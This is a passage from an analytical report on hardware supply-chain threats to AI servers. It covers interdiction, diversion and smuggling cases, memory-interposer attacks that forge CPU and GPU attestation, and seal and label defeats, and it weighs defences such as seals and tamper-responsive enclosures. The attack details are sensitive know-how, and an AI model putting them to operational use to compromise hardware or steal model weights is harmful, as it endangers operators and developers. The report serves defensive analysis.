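An official who ran such operations wrote the article for colleagues, and it came with photographs, so there is little doubt that the NSA did this. The article is weaker evidence of how often the method worked. The official called interdictions some of the unit's "most productive operations" but gave no number of attempts or failures, and had an obvious reason to describe a success. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* points out that the document identifies no Cisco products and no techniques, although one of the photographs showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive still complained to President Obama,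 and by 2015 the company was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses (Schneier 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*).

### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, a US company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to HSToday, Bloomberg's sources said the chips were added during manufacturing, so the story, even if true, is not a case of tampering in transit.

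The story is probably false, at least as Bloomberg told it. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a lie could have had legal consequences. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies (Reuters, *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials*, 2018). Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources and never produced a chip. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the attack plausible but thought that someone would have published a photograph if it had happened on a large scale, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

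Supermicro's test is weaker evidence than its denials suggested. Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had examined a representative sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. The company published neither the report nor the firm's name, as Fortune (2018) noted. A sample would also probably miss a handful of altered boards meant for particular customers.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which alleged that in 2010 the Pentagon found servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips, that in 2014 hackers entered Intel's network through a supplier's update site, and that in 2015 the FBI warned companies about an added chip. These are three different kinds of attack, and the one on Intel used a download, so nobody had to touch the hardware.

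Supermicro (2021) called the new story a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident it was asked about had occurred. The company acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question that it could not verify. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, accepted that some espionage may have taken place but objected to the second-hand sourcing and asked why no spy chip had been found; none seems to have been found since.

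### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day, and the two attacks together killed at least 30 people. Israel had hidden explosives in both kinds of device. Fortune (2024) reported an early theory that agents had intercepted the pagers on their way to Hezbollah, which would have made the attack an example of interdiction.

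Later accounts contradict this theory. Two anonymous retired Israeli agents told the US television programme *60 Minutes* that Israel's foreign intelligence agency, Mossad, had sold the pagers itself through shell companies. According to *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024), one of these companies, in Hungary, worked with the Taiwanese pager company Gold Apollo, which did not know who its real partner was. Dawn recounts that intelligence officers told The New York Times that the Hungarian company also made ordinary pagers for other customers and produced Hezbollah's separately. Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024) reports that Reuters saw photographs of a dismantled battery that hid the explosive, and that a Lebanese source said X-rays could not show the detonator. Anonymous agents may embellish, but these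 accounts come from both sides and are consistent with each other.

On this evidence, the attacker made and sold the pagers, so no trusted party ever sent an unaltered one that could be tampered with in transit. A perfect custody record would have traced every pager back to its source without exposing the plot. Hezbollah could have detected the plot only by investigating who owned its supplier or asking why this model was bulkier than an ordinary pager.

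A spy agency could not copy this exactly with AI hardware, since only a few companies can make a modern accelerator. But it could set up a front company that buys genuine servers, alters them and resells them to a chosen customer. Buyers who use an unfamiliar reseller to get scarce GPUs quickly are the most exposed.

### Trackers in Dell and Supermicro shipments

*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) carries an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected were going to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. Most trackers were in the packaging. In a 2024 case involving Dell servers with NVIDIA chips, two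 people in the trade described large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

Reuters did not name its sources, but court papers offer some support for its report, according to Tom's Hardware. A suspect in a smuggling case told accomplices to check a shipment for a tracker. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, and NVIDIA said it does not install secret trackers in its products. Neither statement conflicts with the report, since Reuters did not say that the manufacturers had installed the trackers.

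A tracker inside a server's case is closer to tampering in transit than one taped inside the shipping box, which leaves the hardware unaltered. However, US law may authorise it, and it can report a position without being connected to the server's electronics. Among public cases involving AI hardware, it is the closest parallel to the NSA's operation, because somebody apparently opened the servers before they reached their recipients. The recipients found some of the trackers. One person told Reuters they had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone.

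### Seized servers and a rack in Shanghai

There is much more evidence of diversion. On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's international airport and found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components". The servers were bound for another Asian country, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026), and officers summoned the freight company involved. On 15 October officers found 30 more in the same zone under a similar false description.

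Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values the October servers at over $12 million and the June ones at about $13 million. Customs officials suspect that the same network was behind both and link it to at least five cases. They have not disclosed the type of chip or the final destination. The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, compared with $180,000 in June, so they probably contained newer accelerators or more of them.

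In November 2026, it emerged that a Chinese company had listed a GB300 NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Bloomberg's reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. The loan documents gave the rack's location as a Shanghai data centre, where US rules would not allow it without a licence.

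Gigabyte then used its own records to trace the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that the company had shipped the rack legally as a sample unit, under an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. The shipment to Malaysia is therefore well established, but the evidence that the rack reached Shanghai depends on what a borrower told a bank and regulators, though a borrower would take a considerable risk by pledging a rack it did not have.

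This rack left its declared route despite a written promise and a weight of about 1.5 tonnes, and its maker did not find out for about a year. NVIDIA's chief executive had once claimed that GB300 racks were too big to smuggle.

None of these cases shows any sign that anyone altered the machines' electronics. Smugglers want working hardware and have little reason to open it except to look for trackers. The declared buyer or a broker also helps them, so nobody at the declared destination complains when the machine fails to arrive. A state agency that interdicts a rack bound for an AI developer would lack such help and would have to return the rack, apparently untouched, to a waiting customer. Diversion is good evidence that paperwork and contracts fail to control where servers go, but weak evidence of how easily someone could secretly open one and send it on.

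### No public implant in an AI shipment

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a malicious implant in a shipment of AI accelerators. In its passage on accelerators, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites laboratory research, such as an attack that reconstructed neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic, but no cases from the field.

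This absence is weak evidence that interdiction is rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. The public learned of the NSA's programme from documents an insider leaked, not from a customer who found an implant. Few buyers look for implants, and a company that found one might keep quiet to protect its reputation or help an investigation.

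The absence of public reports is still some evidence against such tampering, since China had as much reason to publicise an American implant as it did a backdoor in the H20. The resellers who took servers apart to look for trackers did find them, but they would have missed altered firmware because they were looking for separate devices.

### Would a state interdict AI servers?

Because there is no public case, any estimate of the likelihood has to start from a state's incentives. The argument that a state would tamper with AI servers in transit is that they hold some of the most valuable data in the world, travel along routes an intelligence agency can discover, and stop for long enough to be altered. The buyer is unlikely to notice, and the implant then sits inside a network that hackers may be unable to enter from outside.

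An eight-GPU server is clearly a valuable target, since it can hold a complete copy of a large model. But an implant that steals weights also has to send them out. The device in Syria was part of an internet backbone, which gave it an easy route to the NSA, and it still took months to call back. An implant in an accelerator may never be able to send anything out if the cluster has no direct internet connection. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights against leading state hackers include hardware limits on how fast data can leave, which would slow the theft even if the attacker had beaten every other defense. Sabotage doesn't require sending data out, but an attacker who cannot communicate with the implant has to decide in advance when it will act.

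Finding the right machine is harder than finding the route. Tony Sager, a former NSA vulnerability researcher, told the security journalist Brian Krebs that an attacker who alters components at their source often cannot tell which customer will use them. Attacks on distribution had worked better, he said, because they let the attacker choose particular machines (Krebs 2018). A rack in transit is already assigned to a customer, though the attacker may not know what the customer will use it for.

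An attacker who doesn't know which servers will run a model is much less likely to reach an unreleased model on a few machines than a model that runs across the whole fleet. Suppose an operator loads a model on a fraction p of its servers, chosen without regard to how they were delivered, and the attacker has altered k of the servers. The chance that at least one altered server receives the model is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a secret model runs on 1% of the servers, ten implants give the attacker about a 10% chance and a hundred give about 63%. If a popular model runs on half the servers, five implants give about a 97% chance.

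Buyers can also hide who they are. Sager described "blind buys", in which the US government buys equipment without the seller knowing who the customer is. This might work for a few servers, but hiding the buyer of several hundred racks would be difficult. It can also backfire if the purchase goes through an obscure intermediary, because an attacker's front company would want that role.

The time available depends on which state is attacking. NSA staff had help from other US agencies, and much of the equipment was leaving the United States. Servers for American AI developers typically pass through Taiwan, Malaysia or Mexico, so China, the rival those developers worry about most, does not control customs along the usual route. It would need to recruit someone in a warehouse or freight company. The smuggling cases suggest that some people in the trade will break the law for money, but helping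 to hide an implant in a rack for a well-known customer is much riskier. An agency also has to finish before the buyer notices the delay. The rack's 1.5-tonne weight makes that harder, though someone could work on a single tray or a spare part instead.

Buyers can verify little on their own, and Sager doubted that monitoring network traffic would reliably reveal an implant, because it is too easy to hide. But AI servers break down often, so technicians open them and send boards back to people who know the design. Sager also pointed out that the attacker's risk of discovery grows with the number of compromised machines. If, for illustration, each altered server has a 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 10% for five servers and 87% for a hundred. A hundred implants would make it fairly likely that one ends up in a server handling a closely held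 model, but at that rate someone would also very likely find one and start checking the rest.

The claim that interdiction beats remote hacking is the weakest part of the argument. According to MacDailyNews (2013), Der Spiegel reported that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, and that by far most of the implants were installed over the internet. The NSA therefore used interdiction for only a small share of its implants, even though its interdiction programme is the best documented. Remote attackers can try again if they fail, whereas interdiction gets one chance while the hardware is in transit. Remote attackers can also exploit flaws in management controllers that operators have been slow to patch, without needing anyone near the machine.

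Interdiction makes more sense when these cheaper methods have failed. The NSA article recommended it for "hard target networks". The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain and physical attacks are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats hardware backdoors as a minor concern in most settings but highly relevant when the opponent is one of the most capable states. A state that wants a model's weights would probably try remote access first, then recruiting an employee, and only then attacking the hardware. The risk is therefore small for most buyers of AI servers. It is larger for the few developers whose models a major state would spend heavily to obtain, and it will grow if their networks become much harder to break into.

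## What someone with the hardware in hand can change

An attacker with a server on a workbench can make alterations ranging from changing a setting, which takes minutes, to working inside a chip's package, which takes a specialist laboratory. The quick changes leave no visible trace, but the machine's own security checks should catch most of them. An added device can get past those checks, in which case someone has to inspect the hardware to find it.

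### From a changed setting to an opened chip

Someone who can start the server or log in to its BMC can turn off secure boot, add a remote-access account or switch off a GPU's confidential computing mode. These changes don't steal anything themselves, but they make a later intrusion easier. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that attestation should reveal such changes on NVIDIA's H100, because the GPU's signed report includes its security settings. NVIDIA also has a developer mode that keeps data encrypted but turns on counters that can hint at what a program is doing. NVIDIA (2025) states that a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. A new BMC account would not appear in a GPU's report, so the owner has to check for it separately.

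Replacing firmware gives an attacker lasting access. It can take minutes through the normal update path, or hours if the attacker has to remove and rewrite a flash chip. Secure boot should refuse unsigned versions. Gu and colleagues explain that the customer also has to compare the firmware listed in the attestation report with the current release to catch a signed version that the maker has since withdrawn. Components outside both checks are the weakest. A GPU's report does not cover a power supply's firmware, for example, and the makers of small components may check signatures carelessly or not at all.

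Swapping a component takes little time at the machine, since the attacker can prepare the replacement elsewhere. An altered network card is far more useful to a spy than an altered fan because it has its own processor and a connection to the outside. For GPUs, the main obstacle is a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 during manufacture, so an imitation cannot sign a valid attestation report. Another genuine H100 can, and a customer who checks only that the GPU is genuine will miss the swap. To detect it, the owner has to compare the GPU's identity with a record of the one that left the factory. Memory modules and cables may have no such key, and some BMCs accept any part attached to the management bus.

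An interposer is a device inserted into an electrical connection to observe or change the signals passing through it. Fitting one into a slot can take minutes, while soldering one onto a board takes hours and skill. The parts on both sides are genuine and run unaltered firmware, so both can still pass attestation. Encrypting and authenticating the traffic should make an interposer useless. Without that protection, someone has to see the device by eye or on an X-ray, or notice that the connection has become less reliable.

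Altering the inside of a chip package takes the most time, money and skill. It could give an attacker data that no external connection carries. Attestation would probably miss it, since the chip would still hold its original key. Detailed imaging might find the change if the buyer had a known good chip for comparison, but few buyers could do this for every GPU.

### Where confidential computing stops

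Confidential computing seems to address these risks because it treats the machine's operator as a possible attacker. In its version, NVIDIA assumes that attackers may change GPU settings, install other firmware, record PCIe traffic or pull the GPU out. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a GPU in confidential mode disables JTAG and limits outside management tools, such as the BMC, to basic readings of the card's health.

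The same white paper says NVIDIA's protection covers "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones. Its examples of basic attacks are interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the plug-in modules that hold the host processor's working data. NVIDIA controls only part of this protection, because its confidential mode works together with a confidential virtual machine whose memory is encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor. Both companies exclude interposers on the memory connection from what they protect against, but a customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could reasonably believe that somebody has covered this attack.

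Protection between components also depends on the product and the mode. Protected PCIe, the mode for eight Hopper GPUs, leaves NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software arrived after the chips, however. In August 2025, according to the release notes, each confidential virtual machine could still use only one Blackwell GPU, so a model running across eight had no confidential mode available. NVIDIA now lists the HGX B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted links. For the Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

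In the Hermes attack of 2021, Zhu and colleagues recorded the unencrypted PCIe traffic between a processor and a GPU and reconstructed whole neural networks from it. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode now encrypt this traffic with a number that changes for every message, so the same data looks different each time and a recording like the one Hermes used would be unreadable. The receiving end also checks a tag on each message, and altered or repeated messages fail this check.

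The Hermes attack is obsolete only against machines that run in this mode. An ordinary server still sends a model's weights over PCIe unencrypted when it loads them into the GPUs. Even for machines in this mode, Gu, Valdez and colleagues say only that encryption makes such snooping "more challenging", in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. According to slides for the paper, the H100 encrypts the content of control messages but not the details of the queue that holds them. This exposes much less than unencrypted weights would, though an observer may learn something about the work in progress.

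### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Memory is harder to encrypt well than a link. A link carries messages in order, so both ends can keep count and use a fresh number to encrypt each one. A processor reads and writes memory in any order, so it would have to store and protect a separate counter for every small block. Early versions of Intel's confidential computing did something like this for a few hundred megabytes on personal computers. Servers may have to protect a terabyte or more, and Intel and AMD dropped the counters on them to save space and run faster.

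Their server processors use the block's address instead, so the same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. This is called deterministic encryption. Someone who can watch the memory connection cannot read the data directly, but can see when a value repeats and can sometimes work out what it is by comparing it with known values.

In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses in memory traffic to follow a protected program's behaviour (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The equipment for such attacks reportedly cost about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss. In 2025 three studies used equipment that cost no more than a laptop to attack Intel's SGX, which protects parts of a program; Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines; and AMD's equivalent of TDX, SEV-SNP.

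| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Reported cost | Under €50 | Just under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; a way past SEV-SNP | Keys that SGX uses for attestation | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; private keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP |
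| GPU attestation | No reported effect | No reported effect | NVIDIA's check passed while the work ran unprotected |
| Vendors' answers | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Intel offers partial protection on newer processors | Intel: out of scope | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned; NVIDIA: physical controls reduce the risk |

Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker's program can access a protected program's data. Intel says a mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against this by checking whether memory contents have changed. That mode does not stop attackers who only record memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

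*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI because it got around the GPU's attestation without breaking the GPU. A customer who wants to run a confidential workload asks for one report from the processor and another from the GPU. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and used it to forge the processor's report. They then passed on a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, which worked because NVIDIA's report did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, ran without any protection while their checks still passed.

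Attestation is also the main way to notice changed settings and firmware, so a forged or borrowed report makes those changes harder to detect. The GPU's own key stayed secret, and an owner who keeps a list of its GPUs' identities could spot a report from a GPU that isn't on it. The risk is to customers who rent machines in someone else's building and accept a report from any genuine GPU.

Intel did not plan to give the DDR4 attacks CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in public catalogues, so an operator who relies on those catalogues could easily miss them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. Intel told the press that full protection would add too much to the cost of running servers. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure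 enclave defenses*, found that the chipmakers don't make these exclusions prominent, and quotes NVIDIA material that claims protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The chipmakers' case is reasonable for a guarded data centre if the server arrived unaltered. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting such attacks, agrees that machines in tightly guarded buildings resist them better, since somebody has to install the interposer. If that happens in a warehouse, however, the server carries the interposer past the guards, and a cloud customer cannot see which warehouses the server passed through.

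A lasting fix needs new processors, because Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption with an update. Until then, Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from processors known to be in secure places. Intel likewise says platform owners can show which machines are theirs. This shuts out an attacker who buys a server and extracts its key at home, but it works less well against tampering in transit. If someone copied a processor's key before delivery, the processor would still be on the approved list, and the copy would be useful for as long as the key stayed valid.

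### What a shipped implant has to do alone

In all three studies the researchers controlled the machine they attacked. This fairly represents a dishonest data-centre operator, who can stay beside the running server, install software on it, try again after a crash and hide the equipment before visitors arrive. But someone who alters a server during shipping has to finish before knowing what the buyer will run on it. The implant must start by itself, keep working after restarts and software changes, and cause no fault that would lead a technician to inspect the server.

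For the memory attacks, the biggest difference is that someone with the hardware in hand can control its software. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules before it will turn on SGX or TDX. These have 16 channels between them, and the equipment used in TEE.fail could monitor only one. Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel, and they timed the protected program to suit their recorder. A device left unattended on one channel would see only a scattered fraction of the encrypted traffic, with no control over the timing.

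An implant also has to send out the data it steals. A weak radio that sends 10 kilobytes a second would need more than three years to send a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only a few milliseconds to send a 32-byte signing key. Stealing keys is therefore far more practical than stealing weights, if the attacker can later reach a system where the key is useful. An implant that can use the server's own network connection doesn't need a radio, but its traffic is then subject to any limits the operator puts on outgoing data.

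Inspection may be the easiest of these hurdles, since few buyers look closely. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. That can be true of the machine's logs, but the attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and a technician replacing that module would handle it.

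Battering RAM comes closest to a shipped implant because the device is small and, as Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes, an attacker can steal data remotely once the altered module is in place. But the attacker still needs control of the host's software, which on an ordinary server is enough to read the weights without any implant. The device therefore helps only where confidential computing keeps the operating system from reading the data. The published version also works only on DDR4, while new AI servers generally use DDR5.

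TEE.fail might suit an attacker who has a server on a bench for a day, though it would make a poor implant. Goodin reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attacker doesn't have to reconnect it after the attack. An attacker could take the attestation key, remove the equipment and send the server on with nothing inside for an inspector to find. This would be of little use against a buyer who trusts its own machines because of where they are kept, and of more use against a cloud company whose customers rely on attestation.

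A Hermes-style recorder would still work on a server without link encryption, but it would have to store or send an enormous amount of data, so it is more practical for a visitor with equipment than for a hidden chip. Altering firmware is the best method for tampering during shipping. It needs no extra hardware, adds nothing that an X-ray would show, and may be able to use the machine's network connection. But secure boot and attestation are strongest against altered firmware, so an attacker would look for a component that they do not cover. A state that intercepted an AI server would probably try altering its firmware before adding a device.

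### Memory inside the package

The high-bandwidth memory that holds a model's weights is the hardest part of an accelerator to reach, because short, dense connections under protective layers join it to the processor. Unlike a memory module in a slot, it leaves no gap for an interposer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues judge that opening the package to probe these connections carries a high chance of destroying the chip. A crated GPU also has no weights in its memory to steal, so an attacker would have to open the package, leave something inside that worked for months, and close it again without leaving a mark.

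NVIDIA's H100 controls which parts of the system may read its protected memory but does not encrypt that memory, because the design treats opening the package as impractical. NVIDIA adds encryption where memory chips sit outside the package and are easier to reach, as on its RTX PRO 6000 accelerator. It does not specify in its release notes whether that encryption is deterministic. This matters because the traffic recorded in TEE.fail was also encrypted. The same question applies to the Vera Rubin rack, which VentureBeat describes as encrypting every bus.

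The weights are also at risk when nobody opens the GPU package. They reach the package from a drive through the host, and data computed from them leaves over links that may not be encrypted. An attacker with access to the GPU's software could look for flaws in its signed firmware, and researchers have found ways to learn about a GPU's workload from its electromagnetic emissions.

Data inside the package is unencrypted, so someone who got in would face no second barrier. The cost of watching a memory connection fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 in roughly five years, mostly because researchers found that old second-hand equipment would work. Opening a package is unlikely to become cheap in the same way, since each failed attempt can destroy a GPU. But a state that wanted one developer's model badly enough could afford the failures and buy its own GPUs to practise on.

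## Seals, enclosures and tamper response

To alter a server in transit, someone almost always has to open something first, such as a crate, a case or a chip package. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines three properties that can help defend against this. Tamper evidence means that an inspector can notice interference quickly and cheaply. Tamper resistance makes interference too expensive for some attackers. Tamper response is an action that a device takes when it detects interference, such as deleting its keys.

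A product can have tamper evidence, tamper resistance or tamper response without the other two. A paper sticker across the seam of a server case provides only evidence, because anyone can tear it and the machine keeps running. A strong lock on a server cage provides only resistance, because someone with a copied key leaves no mark and triggers nothing. A switch under the lid that wipes a cryptographic key provides only response, because anyone with a screwdriver can open the case, and it looks the same once closed. If the intruder can load a new cryptographic key, a buyer who never recorded the old one receives a machine that seems to work perfectly.

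Tamper evidence is the most useful of the three in transit. The attacker needs the buyer to accept the altered server, and a buyer who sees a torn seal can send the server back. A signing key copied in a warehouse also loses its value to the attacker once the owner learns of the copy and stops trusting the key. Tamper response matters more when an attacker can use a stolen secret immediately, for example if an operator ships a drive that still holds model weights.

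### Tape, bolts, labels and glitter

A seal records entry but, unlike a lock, does not delay it. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) makes this distinction and adds that a seal is only as good as the procedures for buying, storing, fitting and inspecting it. Johnston worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and studied seals for more than a decade.

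Adhesive seals are tapes or labels that break up or reveal a pattern when someone peels them off. In *Security Seals* (2003), the US Defense Security Service asked security managers to put them over the seams and screws of computers, to number them, and to guard the unused ones. Someone with access to the unused stock could reseal a case with a genuine seal that differed from the original only in its number.

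A bolt seal is a steel pin that snaps into a metal body through the hasp of a container door, so removing it normally means cutting it. For shipments of weapons or classified material, the US Navy's engineering command, NAVFAC, requires a bolt seal, a cable seal or one particular kind of strap. These protect the container door but don't show what happened to a crate before loading, and an intruder may not need the door. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) found that containers are typically easy to break into and repair without touching the seal.

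Serial-number labels identify a machine, and people easily mistake them for seals. Johnston warns that bar codes and radio tags are rarely much use for detecting tampering because an attacker can generally move or counterfeit them.

Random patterns are harder to copy than numbers. The sender can paint clear glitter varnish over a screw, photograph it, and send the photograph to the recipient by a separate route. A forger can print any number, but would have to place every flake of glitter by hand. Ordinary seals also pick up individual scratches, and according to the seal vendor's guide *Maintain a Robust Program to Verify and Inspect Seals*, some highly sensitive programmes photograph each seal at the start and end of its use and compare the pictures. Putting two seals on each of the 27 trays in a standard 72-GPU rack would require 54 comparisons, and a tired inspector may start approving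 seals without checking them properly.

### Los Alamos tests 244 seals

Johnston and colleagues studied 244 kinds of seal in detail, from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones, with prices that differed by a factor of 10,000. They counted a seal as defeated only if the attacker removed it and resealed the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. A practised person working alone with low-tech methods could defeat every one of them.

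| Fastest attack on each seal | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat it | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

An extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Over half of the seals were in use for critical applications, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

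Earlier rounds at Los Alamos gave similar results. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers defeated all 79 seals they examined. In another round, the laboratory reported defeat times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes.

The figures make an attack look somewhat easier than it would be in a freight warehouse, because they cover only the work on the seal itself by someone who had practised it. Becoming proficient often took much longer than thinking of the attack, and an intruder also has to reach the seal unobserved. The tests are about twenty years old, and some newer seals may do better. But Andrew Appel, in a 2011 study of voting machines whose abstract Schneier quotes in *Security Seals*, also concluded that attackers can usually defeat seals easily, given how people make and use them.

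Johnston rejects the view that seals are useless, and complains that people tend to swing to it from blind trust. Johnston and colleagues knew a simple, cheap countermeasure to 60% of the attacks, more often a change in how people fit and inspect the seal than a change to the seal itself. Another 27% had workable but more demanding countermeasures. Inspectors need to know the most likely attacks on the seal they are checking, and to practise on many attacked samples. Johnston and colleagues found many users unwilling or unable to pay for this.

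A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an intrusion until somebody inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a new seal. An "anti-evidence" seal instead stores a secret when the sender installs it and erases the secret when anyone opens the container, so the intruder has no damage to repair.

One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and computes a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. When its light sensor detects that the container is open, it erases the key and permanently displays the time and that minute's code. The recipient reports both to the sender, who can check the code. An intruder who opens the container earlier sees only the code for that minute and can't calculate the one the recipient should see. Each letter has 13 possible values, so the intruder's single guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. The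 recipient can't falsely claim to have inspected the container, because only someone who opened it knows the code. The parts cost $8.

Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security as high but called their ratings speculation, since none of their prototypes was a finished product.

### Labels on dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors described a scheme that relied on moving labels. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers.

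The manufacturer audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce planned its own inspection for that December. The Justice Department alleges that, before this inspection, two brokers unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and fix them to the boxes and the dummies, and repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the serial numbers came off the real servers, which the Justice Department's announcement does not mention.

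One of the two brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Supermicro. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges against him and was due to stand trial in November. The third defendant was still a fugitive in October.

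As in the other diversion cases, the buyer was deceiving the manufacturer, and nobody is accused of altering a working server. But the same method would work on a buyer, because a label that comes off whole with warm air can also be put on an altered machine. A label therefore did not prove that the machine bearing it was the original. The warehouse's surveillance cameras were more useful because they recorded the brokers at work. An auditor would also have discovered the deception at once by switching on a few of the servers.

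Prosecutors also allege that insiders weakened the checks, a problem that better stickers would not have fixed. Nonpro Archive reports that when the manufacturer's compliance team held up shipments and began audits, Liaw and the third defendant worked to lift the holds and undermine the review.

Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports a cruder relabelling alleged in a separate case. A New York man was charged in December 2025 with hiring workers to replace NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors said an undercover agent watched them do it in a New Jersey warehouse.

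### Enclosures that hold their own key

An enclosure can offer more protection than a seal because it surrounds the hardware and can respond to tampering. The usual design has a mesh of fine conducting tracks in its walls. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (how much electric charge it stores at a given voltage), and a drill or probe that breaks a track changes the reading. The circuit can detect this only while it has power.

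A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can remove that limitation. It relies on tiny differences that arise in manufacturing and that nobody chose or can easily reproduce. When the walls of the enclosure supply those differences, it works like this:

1. At the factory, the device measures the electrical properties of its finished enclosure.
2. It computes a key from the measurements and uses it to encrypt something it needs, such as its private signing key.
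3. It keeps the encrypted version and discards the key and the measurements.
4. At every start, it measures the enclosure again, computes the same key and decrypts what it needs.
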